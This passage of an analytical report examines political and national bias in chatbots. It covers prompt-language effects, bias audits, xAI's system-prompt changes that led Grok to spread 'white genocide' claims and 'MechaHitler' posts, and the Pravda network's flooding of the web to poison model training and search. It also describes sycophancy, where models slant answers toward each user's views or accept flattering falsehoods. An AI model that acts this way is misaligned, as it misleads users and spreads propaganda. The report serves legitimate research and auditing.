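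DeepSeek favoured its home country only in comparison with the other models. In its own ratings, Macron scored above Xi, and the highest-rated countries were Taiwan and Japan. Mistral, a French model, didn't rate Macron higher than the other models did. Grok rated Zelenskyy highly, although Elon Musk was publicly criticising him at the time.

To measure the effect of language, the researchers also questioned DeepSeek and the OpenAI model in simplified Chinese, used in mainland China, and traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. Ratings of Xi and of China were higher in Chinese than in English, and DeepSeek was especially favourable to Xi in simplified Chinese. The OpenAI model's ratings varied with language in much the same way, but it rated Xi far lower than DeepSeek did. The ratings therefore depended on both the language of the prompt and the model.

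The study collected between 1,200 and 10,000 survey runs per model. Each run asked the same model the same few questions, so the runs are not equivalent to separate respondents in an opinion poll. The significance tests show that the ratings are stable across runs, but they don't show that another wording would produce the same ratings.

Before giving Xi its higher rating, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that it had to acknowledge his role in China's development "while avoiding commentary on domestic policies". This looks more like a rule learned in post-training than an opinion learned from web text, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately describe how it reached its answer.

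In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Maarten Buyl and colleagues started with ordinary prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden" instead of directly requesting a rating, which is an odd thing to ask a chatbot for. In a new conversation, they showed the same model the description it had written and asked it to judge what the writer probably thought of the person. They did this for 19 models, 3,991 political figures and the six official languages of the United Nations.

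Prompts in Chinese produced more favourable descriptions of pro-China figures, and prompts in Russian produced more critical descriptions of the West. The models also differed in similar ways depending on where they were made. Western models described figures associated with human rights, equality and minorities more favourably, while Chinese models described China's critics less favourably.

One of the study's comparisons is between Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English. The Chinese group was more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, and the American group to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. This shows how much the answers two users get can differ, but it doesn't separate the effect of the prompt language from that of the model's origin. The regional averages may also mix the two effects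 a little, because the researchers tested each model only in the languages it supports. Each model also graded its own descriptions, so some of the differences could come from the grading.

Models from different makers in the same country also differ. Among American models prompted in English, Google's Gemini favoured figures with progressive values, while Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Baidu's model was more favourable to China and Russia than Alibaba's. The study's co-author Tijl De Bie told the news site PsyPost that the effects may be relatively small in isolation (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

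*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) shows a clearer effect of who made the model. The researchers asked nine models about 24 political issues, first in English. DeepSeek took the Chinese government's side on all five questions about China. The other eight models took the opposite side on minority rights, Xinjiang and the South China Sea, though Mistral and Gemini agreed with DeepSeek that China's rule over Tibet was justified.

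DeepSeek mostly held to these positions when the researchers reworded the questions, added arguments or changed the language. The exceptions were minority rights, where at least one rewording reversed its answer, and Xinjiang, where the paper's table records two changes. Its answers on other subjects were less stable. Switching language changed its stance on seven issues, more than for any other model. A policy or targeted training would be expected to make its answers firm mostly on China. But DeepSeek was the only Chinese model in the study, so the result can't show that Chinese models in general behave this way.

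A small change to the prompt removed an apparent pro-American preference in GigaChat-Max, a model from the Russian bank Sberbank. In the study of historical disputes by Salnikov and colleagues, the model preferred the American account to the Soviet one in 64% of its answers and to the Chinese one in 71.4%. When the prompt named the country behind each account, the second figure fell to 14.3%, and the model mostly called both accounts equally correct.

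### Disputes in the claimants' own languages

Territorial disputes are useful for testing the effect of a prompt's language because the rival claimants often speak different languages. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) built a dataset called BorderLines from 251 disputed territories listed on Wikipedia. They asked models which country each territory belonged to, in English and in the claimants' languages. When one country controlled the territory, GPT-4 named that country 76.9% of the time if asked in that country's language and 63.2% if asked in the other claimants' languages.

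GPT-4 is several generations old, but the study also compares models before and after fine-tuning, which is rare. The two figures were 71.6% and 36.9% for the open base model BLOOM (7.1 billion weights), and 67.1% and 48.9% after it was fine-tuned on instructions. The gap between languages therefore existed before post-training, which narrowed it.

This result is weak evidence that the gap comes from pretraining text because of how the researchers scored these models. They compared the probabilities of the countries' names, and "Morocco" is presumably more common than "Spain" in Arabic text on any subject. A base model could therefore show a large gap without having learned anything about who owns Ceuta.

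Alali and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models. On seven disputes between countries with different languages, the models changed sides when the prompt's language changed in 18 of 49 cases (36.7%). GPT-4o-mini backed Greece's claim to the Aegean islands when prompted in Greek and Turkey's when prompted in Turkish. In English, it chose Greece under all three wordings of the prompt.

Some of the other reversals might have happened without any change of language. On Kashmir, eight of the nine models were inconsistent when the researchers reworded the English question. The researchers also call language the most effective of their four ways to change a model's stance, but they counted a change if either side's language produced one, so language had two chances to change the stance while each of the other methods had one.

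Changing the language of a prompt can change a model's answer, but not always in favor of a country where that language is spoken. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, without any retrieved documents, assigned the Spratly Islands to China when asked in Chinese and to Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese, English, Malay or Tagalog, although Malaysia and the Philippines have their own claims. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty to 17 models in English and traditional Chinese. Fifteen gave inconsistent answers across the two languages. The exceptions were GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5.2, both from OpenAI.

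Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 112 languages. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored their agreement with ten pro-Russian statements about the war in Ukraine and ten matching pro-Ukrainian ones. Subtracting the average score for the second group from that for the first gives a balance between −100, fully on Ukraine's side, and +100, fully on Russia's. The models sided with Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts:

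| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.72 |
| Sango | −27.31 |

Chupilkin then matched languages to countries. Countries whose languages produced less pro-Ukrainian answers tended to have given Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71 across 41 donors), and their people tended to view Russia more favourably (0.57 across 35 countries). He suggests that both sides' wartime messages spread into many languages and then into training text, but he doesn't trace any messages into that text.

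The figure for Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, suggests that poor comprehension may explain part of the pattern. A model that is weak in a language will probably give statements in it middling scores. If it does this for both sides' statements, the balance moves towards zero, which on this scale looks like sympathy for Russia. Laos and the Maldives are also near the Russian end, and their languages have little text online. Poor comprehension can't explain the result for Mandarin, which has plenty. Asking the same models to score uncontroversial statements in each language could test this explanation. All three models are American, so the study can't show whether the maker's country affects the results.

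The language of a prompt also affects whom models credit with inventions and discoveries. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from China, the United States and France about 21 disputed cases in 12 languages. When asked in Russian who invented the radio, the models mentioned Alexander Popov 85% of the time, compared with about half the time in other languages. Across all the disputes, asking in a claimant's language raised the odds that the models mentioned that claimant by about 80%, which would turn a 50% chance into 64%. The language made little difference for claimants such as Bell and Newton, because the models named them almost every time in every language.

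Naming Popov isn't the same as favouring the Russian government, and 95% of the answers acknowledged a rival or a dispute. But the result fits the idea that models retrieve different facts in different languages, even where a company would have little reason to intervene. It also suggests that fame in English carries over into other languages more easily than fame in Russian or Chinese does.

None of these studies can isolate the training text as the cause because, as *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) points out, a language can't be separated from the texts that make it up. The same uncertainty about the cause applies to Bladon and Bent's finding that Mistral favoured France only when asked in French. The results also don't always follow national lines. In the diplomatic scenarios in *The Shibboleth Effect*, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more cooperative advice in Turkish than in English.

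### Forced choices and free answers

Many of these tests require the model to choose a side. Some of Alali and colleagues' questions, for example, end with a list such as "[Russia, Ukraine]". A chatbot that would normally describe both positions then has to give an answer it might never have given a user.

Paul Röttger and colleagues made this objection influential with *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). As Haller and colleagues summarise the result, a model's measured bias depends heavily on whether it must choose from a list or can answer in its own words. The same model can choose one side's answer from a list and then argue for the other side when it writes freely. Neither answer is the model's "real" opinion, because the forced choice can turn a faint preference into a definite answer, and the free answer also depends on what the model has learned about tone, balance and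 caution.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the format. Haller and colleagues asked a small Llama 3.1 model whether innocent people have no need to fear state security measures, and it leaned towards "no". When they reworded the question to ask about a person who has committed no crime being anxious about such measures, without changing what "yes" meant, it leaned towards "yes". Every model Alali and colleagues tested reversed at least one stance after a simple rewording, and Mistral 7B reversed 11 out of 24.

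In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) argues that forced choices don't reflect how people normally use chatbots and that political quizzes have biases of their own. He had relied on such quizzes a year earlier. Such quizzes are a poor way to estimate what users see, but they are still useful for comparing two versions of one model, since any distortion from the format may be similar in both.

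### The Washington Post's audit

In 2026, the *Washington Post* put political questions from an earlier Dartmouth and Stanford study to the models behind several chatbots and collected very short, open-ended answers. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Schaul (2026) reports in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time.

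Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left's side in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Even models with conservative branding leaned left. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Arya, which the right-wing site Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one.

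The main objection is that the system prompt limited every answer to 30 words, which is barely enough for one argument, so a model that would normally present two may drop one. Anthropic replied that Claude generally has more space for context, and OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings. An independent rerun with the limit in place got results similar to the *Post*'s. Without the limit, Claude gave far fewer one-sided answers, but most answers from OpenAI's model still presented only the left's side. That share fell to about a third when the rerun also removed the *Post*'s other instructions, such as writing at a ninth-grade level. Even then, the model's answers were often closer to the left's position.

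The 30-word limit can't be the whole explanation, because every model had the same limit and Gemini still gave both sides. If space were the only problem, a model should also drop the left's argument about as often as the right's, but OpenAI's model almost always dropped the right's. The audit is therefore reasonable evidence of which side a model keeps when it has room for only one, but weak evidence of how often ChatGPT gives users a one-sided answer.

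Some of the questions also inflate the number of left-leaning answers. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument for doing so, and a simple "no" presumably counted as left-leaning, although plenty of conservatives would say the same. The *Post* did ask each question five times to check that the answers were stable, and it published its prompt and code, which made it possible to test the effect of the word limit.

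### OpenAI tests its own models

OpenAI had reached a more flattering result in October 2025, with its evaluation of about 500 questions. The company scored each answer for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

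The liberal and conservative versions of the emotionally charged questions, which produced the most bias, differ in content as well as tone. The liberal question about the border asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum, so the model has to explain a policy. The conservative one calls migration an invasion and asks why the military isn't there to stop it, so the model has to explain the lack of a policy. The liberal questions had a stronger effect, which could mean that OpenAI's models agree more readily with liberals or that those questions were harder to answer neutrally.

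OpenAI wrote the questions, the definition of bias and the reference answers it used to refine the grading. The grader was GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test. If that model has a slant, it may not detect the same slant in an answer. OpenAI also says it built the evaluation to help train its models, so later scores could improve partly because the models have learned what the test rewards. It published no results for other companies' models.

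OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1% of the political responses could be biased. That would still be far below the *Post*'s 80%, but the two figures come from different models, prompts and definitions. Under OpenAI's definition, if the user asked for a one-sided explanation, a short answer isn't biased merely because it omits the right's argument.

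### Cues from the user and requests for neutrality

A model can also infer something about the person asking from a charged question. Amplifying the user's slant was one of the three most common kinds of bias that OpenAI found. Users can also reveal their politics more directly. Li and colleagues cite Perez and colleagues (2023), who found that a model would take a liberal view with a liberal user and a conservative view with a conservative one. Researchers call this sycophancy. Its direction depends on the user, so a model can test as neutral on average and still slant its answers toward each user's views.

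An opposing argument can have a similar effect. When Alali and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether demands for democracy had triggered the Arab Spring, it answered yes. When they put a brief counterargument before the question, it answered that democracy was not the main motivation. Such arguments changed GPT-5's stance on 3 of the 24 issues, Grok-3-mini's on 1 and Mistral's on 14. A user who includes an argument may be testing it rather than endorsing it, so a model that changes its answer too easily is unhelpful even to someone with no political aim.

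Evidence on nationality comes mostly from telling the model to play a part. Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to begin its answers about disputed territories either "As a citizen of" the country whose language they were using or "As a UN peacekeeper". The table shows how often it named the country in control:

| Instruction | In the controlling country's language | In other claimants' languages | Gap |
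|---|---|---|---|
| no role | 76.9% | 63.2% | 13.7 points |
| UN peacekeeper | 74.6% | 67.7% | 6.9 points |
| citizen | 80.6% | 60.3% | 20.3 points |

The citizen role widened the gap between languages, and the peacekeeper role halved it. Salnikov and colleagues found a far stronger effect when they told models to answer as a Chinese patriot. All four models, including GigaChat, then chose the Chinese account over the American one in more than 90% of their answers. But a patriot role instructs the model to take sides, so these results don't show how much the answers would change if a user merely mentioned being from Shanghai.

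Chang and colleagues told DeepSeek and the OpenAI model how favourably to view a leader, instead of assigning them a nationality, and then asked whether they agreed with various false claims. The more favourable the assigned opinion, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as the claim that Putin rides bears. The OpenAI model's agreement with hostile falsehoods changed much less. An instruction about attitude can therefore change what a model accepts as fact, although the models may partly have been playing the assigned role.

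Asking a model to be neutral changes its answers less than asking it to take a side. When Salnikov and colleagues added a line asking for an unbiased answer, free of stereotypes, GPT-4o-mini's preference for the American account over the Chinese one rose from 81.0% to 83.3%. This was a change in one of 42 answers, three for each of 14 disputes. For each of the other three models, the number of answers favoring the American account changed by only two. Bladon and Bent's instruction to be neutral worked better on Qwen, but about half of the model's preference for China remained.

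The peacekeeper role also made GPT-4's answers less consistent between languages. GPT-4 normally assigned the Golan Heights to Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic, but as a peacekeeper it assigned them to Israel in Hebrew and to Syria in Arabic. On territories without a single controlling country, its consistency fell from 65.6% to 56.3%. A general request for neutrality doesn't specify which part of a model's answer is slanted or what a neutral answer would look like, and the model may have learned different ideas of neutrality in different languages.

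### Three changes to Grok's instructions

Operators can change a chatbot's system prompt for all users at once. Outsiders rarely see this happen, but three incidents at xAI in 2025 made it visible.

In February, users noticed that Grok's displayed reasoning mentioned an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had added the instruction without approval. The company removed it.

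On 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated posts on Musk's social network X, including one about baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation early that morning, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company reversed the change and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

The published prompts show that in July xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Within days, on 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the line. It later mainly blamed other instructions, which told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Those instructions were in outdated code that had been active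 for about 16 hours. The company said the underlying language model hadn't caused the problem.

These incidents come close to an experiment, because the behaviour appeared soon after a change in the instructions and xAI stopped it by changing them back. Retraining a model takes much longer, so it is an unlikely explanation. The May incident is the clearest, since nothing in a question about baseball would lead a model to discuss South Africa. The evidence from February is weaker because it consists mainly of the instruction itself, with no systematic comparison of answers before and after.

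In July, the instructions didn't mention Jews or Hitler, so what Grok wrote about them had to come from its training, the posts it was answering, or both. The instructions made Grok more likely to repeat that content. The Decoder blames xAI's neglect of safety guidelines and the users who provoked the chatbot. Both explanations can be true, because a model with stronger safety training might have refused even with the same instructions and users.

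These incidents don't show how often system prompts cause a slant. The public noticed them because the output was bizarre or because Grok displayed its reasoning. A line that told a chatbot to put one party's argument first would be much harder to spot, and a company that doesn't publish its prompts could leave it there for years. But all three incidents involve one company, so they are no reason to assume that such instructions are common elsewhere.

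Tests over time can detect a change without identifying its cause. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. xAI could have caused that change by retraining Grok, rewriting its prompt, or both. The *Post*'s audit can't show which, because it accessed the models through the developers' APIs and gave them its own system prompt. Its finding that Grok leans left may not apply to the version on X, which runs under xAI's instructions.

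## Tests of chatbots that search the web

An operator writes a chatbot's system prompt, but strangers write the web pages it retrieves, and some of those strangers work for governments.

### How a web page gets into an answer

When someone asks a chatbot who damaged a monastery in Ukraine, a search typically takes four steps:

1. The model turns the question into one or more search queries, such as "Ukraine monastery damage June 2026".
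2. A search engine looks for matching pages in its index, the stock of pages its crawlers have collected, and returns them in ranked order.
3. The chatbot picks some of these pages and places their text in the prompt.
4. The model writes an answer, using both the retrieved text and what it learned in training, and adds links to some of the pages.

The language of a question affects which pages a chatbot finds. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's news, based on articles from the BBC's English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. The chatbots got 79% of the Hindi questions right, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. In one case, a BBC Hindi article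 said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots found English pages that said 10–12%.

For questions in Russian, English Wikipedia and *The Guardian* together received 5.4% of the citations, and the leading Russian-language outlet, RBC, received 2.2%. Retrieval may partly offset the prompt-language effect that Waight and colleagues attribute to training text, because a question in Russian can lead to pages in English. All the queries came from American servers, and search engines adjust their results to the user's location, so the offset may be smaller for users in Russia or India.

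Chatbots also use different search indexes. Claude searches with Brave and Gemini with Google, while ChatGPT has used a mix of Bing and Google, according to *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank that campaigns for a hard line on Iran, Russia and China. Many news outlets block both the crawlers that collect training text and those that fetch pages for live answers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* found that 40% to 50% of reputable news sites, but fewer than 5% of misinformation sites, block ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question.

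The BBC objects to AI crawlers and has threatened to sue companies that ignore its objections. Although every question in the study by Suzgun and colleagues came from a BBC article, Claude and the two OpenAI models almost never cited the BBC. Grok cited it 28.5% of the time, perhaps because xAI is less careful about such restrictions. But GPT-5 still answered 85% of the questions correctly, so it must have found most of the facts elsewhere, and blocking by one outlet does little harm when others cover the same story.

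Search engines generally rank pages by relevance and by signs of authority, such as links from other sites. This favours established outlets, but publishers can also design pages to rank highly. The results can differ a lot between systems. When FDD asked for the latest casualty figures in the war in Ukraine, Claude cited a site from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. A Google search with the same words returned none of the network's pages in its first hundred results.

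Ranking search results can't help when only one side has published anything, a situation researchers call a data void. Lawfare describes a Russian story about a Danish pilot, Jepp Hansen, supposedly killed in a missile strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Hansen didn't exist, so no reputable newspaper had written about him, and anyone who searched for his name would mainly have found material published by the people who invented him. Fact-checkers can fill such a void, but only after the story has spread.

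### The Pravda network

The French government agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024 and called it Portal Kombat. Counts of its sites range from about 150 to over 190. Their addresses include NATO.News-Pravda.com and Trump.News-Pravda.com. Viginum says that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs the sites. They mostly republish machine-translated material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that they publish more than 3.6 million articles a year.

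Few people seem to read the network's sites, which led researchers to suspect that they are meant for software. The researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with text so that language models will pick it up. The text could enter a model's training data, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the network's sites from a multilingual model's training data for this reason. The text could also turn up in live searches. According to Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*, Viginum found that the network used search engine optimisation to make its pages rank higher.

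NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) made the network famous. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, had counted 207 false claims on the network's sites. For its March 2025 audit, it asked ten chatbots about 15 falsehoods it had catalogued. One prompt was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" (Daily Declaration, 2025). According to the AI Incident Database, the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33.55% of their answers, refuted them in 48.22% and gave no response in 18.22%.

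Chatbots repeated Russian propaganda a third of the time when asked about falsehoods that the network is known to have spread. News outlets widely reported this figure, but it doesn't measure how often chatbots repeat propaganda when people ask about Ukraine in general.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, also criticised the methods. NewsGuard hadn't published all its prompts or explained how it scored the answers. Some prompts were designed to get past safety filters, and NewsGuard had mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The researchers then ran their own test with 13 prompts of three kinds:

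- five prompts from NewsGuard's report
- three about well-known falsehoods that major media had already debunked
- five about very specific claims that appeared on Pravda sites and that nobody had publicly debunked

The researchers put each prompt to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok eight times, four times from Manchester and four from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 of those answers were responses to NewsGuard's prompts or the very specific ones. They concluded that chatbots cite the network mainly when they can't find anything better, and found little evidence of successful grooming.

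The test supports the first conclusion better than the second. The comparison uses only three prompts about well-known falsehoods, and a data void and a deliberate campaign can exist together. If somebody invents a story about biological laboratories in Armenia and publishes it on a hundred sites, the void exists because the story is false and new. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target such gaps, but think this network doesn't, because it republishes pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media cover them. Their argument about the network's strategy is reasonable, but a chatbot's user would see the same answer either way.

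In their results, only four of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood used a Pravda link to do so, which does more to weaken the case against the network. Gemini gave about two thirds of those 21 answers, while Copilot produced nearly all the citations of Pravda sites. Most of the errors must therefore have come from elsewhere, such as other websites, the training data, or a tendency to accept whatever the question assumes.

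Blocking the network's sites doesn't necessarily keep its stories out of a chatbot's answers. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, but then began citing the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

Neither of these studies tested what people would have found without a chatbot. In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard included ordinary search engines in a test, which NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions in English about each. One was neutral, such as "did this happen?", and the other assumed the story was true. Six chatbots answered all 30 questions.

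NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met this standard about three quarters of the time on average. All six rejected the premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

Some of the other answers were partly right. NPR classified these as muddled and counted them as failures. For example, when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, Meta AI added that it couldn't find official confirmation.

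NPR compared chatbots with search engines by how often each failed to challenge a falsehood at all. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the false story. This test was lenient on search engines, because one good link among several bad ones was enough to pass, and a real user might click on a bad one. The chatbots still failed less often.

The short AI summaries that search engines place above their links did worse than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories. Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories for which they appeared, but Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

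NPR also found that AI answers and ordinary search results linked to state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates. If chatbots retrieve roughly as much propaganda as search engines but repeat less of it, the difference probably arises when the model evaluates the pages. For example, ChatGPT noted that the numbers for a petition against Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media. The sources may still matter, because Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned media more often than its successful ones. That doesn't prove the pages caused the failures, since a topic with little reliable coverage would produce both more state media links and more errors.

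Google objected that people rarely ask these questions and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The first objection is fair and applies to nearly every audit of this kind.

### Six thousand questions about Ukraine

Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, tried to solve this problem by automatically generating questions from documented Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the results in December 2026.

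The models' answers agreed with Kremlin narratives less than 10% of the time when the questions came from propaganda, and less often still when the questions were based on ordinary news. When the models presented the Kremlin's view of an event, their answers cast doubt on it more than half the time. The models sometimes cited the Pravda network, but they cited reliable news sources far more often.

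Greene and Shapiro (2026) report in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, an article about the study, that which model did best depended on the measure. Gemini didn't cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin views when it presented them, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions. An audit that counted only citations would therefore have ranked Gemini first, even if its answers agreed with the Kremlin more often than ChatGPT's.

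### Why the estimates differ

The audits asked different questions and counted different things:

| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 falsehoods from its own catalogue | repeating the falsehood | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, ten of them on obscure claims | supporting the falsehood | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | the same 13 prompts | citing a Pravda site | 8% |
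| FDD, autumn 2025 | neutral questions about the war in Ukraine | citing a Pravda site or the Russian news agency TASS | 20% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 30 questions about 15 recent falsehoods | failing to debunk clearly | about 25% |
| Greene and Shapiro, published December 2026 | questions based on Kremlin propaganda | agreeing with the Kremlin narrative | under 10% |

Results depend heavily on how hostile the questions are. Chatbots gave wrong answers to about 16% of neutral or biased prompts, roughly half the rate in the 2025 audit, according to unpublished NewsGuard figures reported by the German broadcaster DW. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London-based think tank, found a similar pattern for citations in *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025). ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek cited Russian state-attributed sources in just over 10% of answers to neutral questions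 about the war, and in almost a quarter of answers to questions designed to elicit pro-Russian views. The language of the question made little difference.

Chatbots also fail more often on new false stories and improve once fact checks appear. All the stories in the NPR test were less than eight months old, which may be one reason its failure rate is higher than Greene and Shapiro's. The NPR test counted muddled answers as failures, which is probably another reason.

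The small audits are also imprecise. If a chatbot fails on 5 of 15 falsehoods, the usual 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 12% to 62%. Repeating the same questions averages out some of the randomness in the answers but doesn't make up for a narrow choice of topics. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) found links to pro-Kremlin sources in answers from four of five chatbots, but it used only four questions per chatbot, all containing Kremlin messages.

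How often a study finds chatbots citing propaganda depends on which outlets it counts as propaganda. FDD's main result is that 57% of answers about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan cited "state-aligned propaganda". Its list includes Al Jazeera, which is mainly funded by Qatar. The chatbots cited Al Jazeera 52% of the time, so most of the result depends on how FDD classified this one broadcaster. A study of AI search using different ratings classified Al Jazeera as a high-quality source.

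Greene and Shapiro's study is the best guide to what people see when they ask about the war in general, because it used far more questions and included ordinary ones. The NPR test is more relevant to someone who asks a chatbot whether a fresh rumour is true. Neither gives a rate for real conversations, because nobody outside the companies knows how often people ask each kind of question. Even a low rate leaves some cases, and in July 2026 Nilsson-Julien reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that researchers were still finding citations of a Russian outlet under European sanctions.

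### Which outlets AI search cites

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed more than 366,000 citations in answers to questions that real users asked in spring 2025 on a website for comparing AI search tools. Only 9% of the citations led to news outlets, and a few outlets received a large share of these. OpenAI's models gave 22.8% of their news citations to Reuters and 12.2% to the Associated Press. The top 20 outlets received 67.3% of OpenAI's news citations, but only 31.9% of Google's and 28.5% of those from the AI search company Perplexity.

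The news citations also leaned left:

| Models from | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% |
| Google | 26.3% | 75.2% | 0.8% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 72.8% | 1.2% |

(Google's shares add up to more than 100% in the paper.)

Yang's labels, like Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's "hyperpartisan", describe an outlet's American audience and not necessarily its content. By this measure, the Russian outlet RBC and the Chinese portal Sina both count as left-leaning. El País, Le Monde and RBC together make up more than a quarter of OpenAI's left-leaning citations. The near-absence of right-leaning outlets is harder to attribute to the labelling method.

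Crawler blocking probably doesn't explain why chatbots favor left-leaning outlets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that right-leaning outlets were the least likely to block OpenAI's training crawler, so they should be cited often if access determined citations. Ranking by authority is a more likely cause, and ordinary search engines show a similar lean. Yang describes an experiment by Jaidka and Furniturewala that connected GPT-4o to a news database and compared it with Google News on more than 80,000 queries. The AI tool's sources were slightly less left-leaning than Google's, but more of them were of low quality.

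Commercial agreements may also affect which news sources chatbots use. *Le Monde* is one of the papers that admit OpenAI's crawlers while blocking other companies', and it is among OpenAI's top 20 news sources but not Google's or Perplexity's.

Chatbots also draw more on sources from certain countries. Yang reports that when Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai asked Microsoft's Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 election in five languages, it relied mostly on British and American outlets in all of them. In the BBC-based study by Suzgun and colleagues, nine of the ten most-cited sites were mainly in English, and the tenth was Anadolu, Turkey's state news agency.

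The choice of questions can reverse the ranking of chatbots. In Yang's data, OpenAI's models cited the highest share of high-quality news sources (96.2%) and Perplexity's the lowest (89.7%). *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) used 100 claims on topics prone to misinformation and found that Perplexity's sources were the most credible, while GPT-4o cited non-credible sources more often on sensitive topics.

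Yang cautions that citation counts can't show which part of a system causes these patterns. They also can't show what influenced an answer. In an FDD example, ChatGPT said that Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza but cited two pages that gave 70% and 81%, so counting the links would overstate their influence. NPR cites a study that found that the cited pages didn't support about one in nine of the factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

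### Turning search off

Running the same model with and without search is a more direct test of what retrieval contributes. Suzgun and colleagues did this with their English questions. The chatbots got 89% to 97% right with search and 51% to 61% without it. Without search, Grok's errors rose from less than one a day to about 12 in 25 questions.

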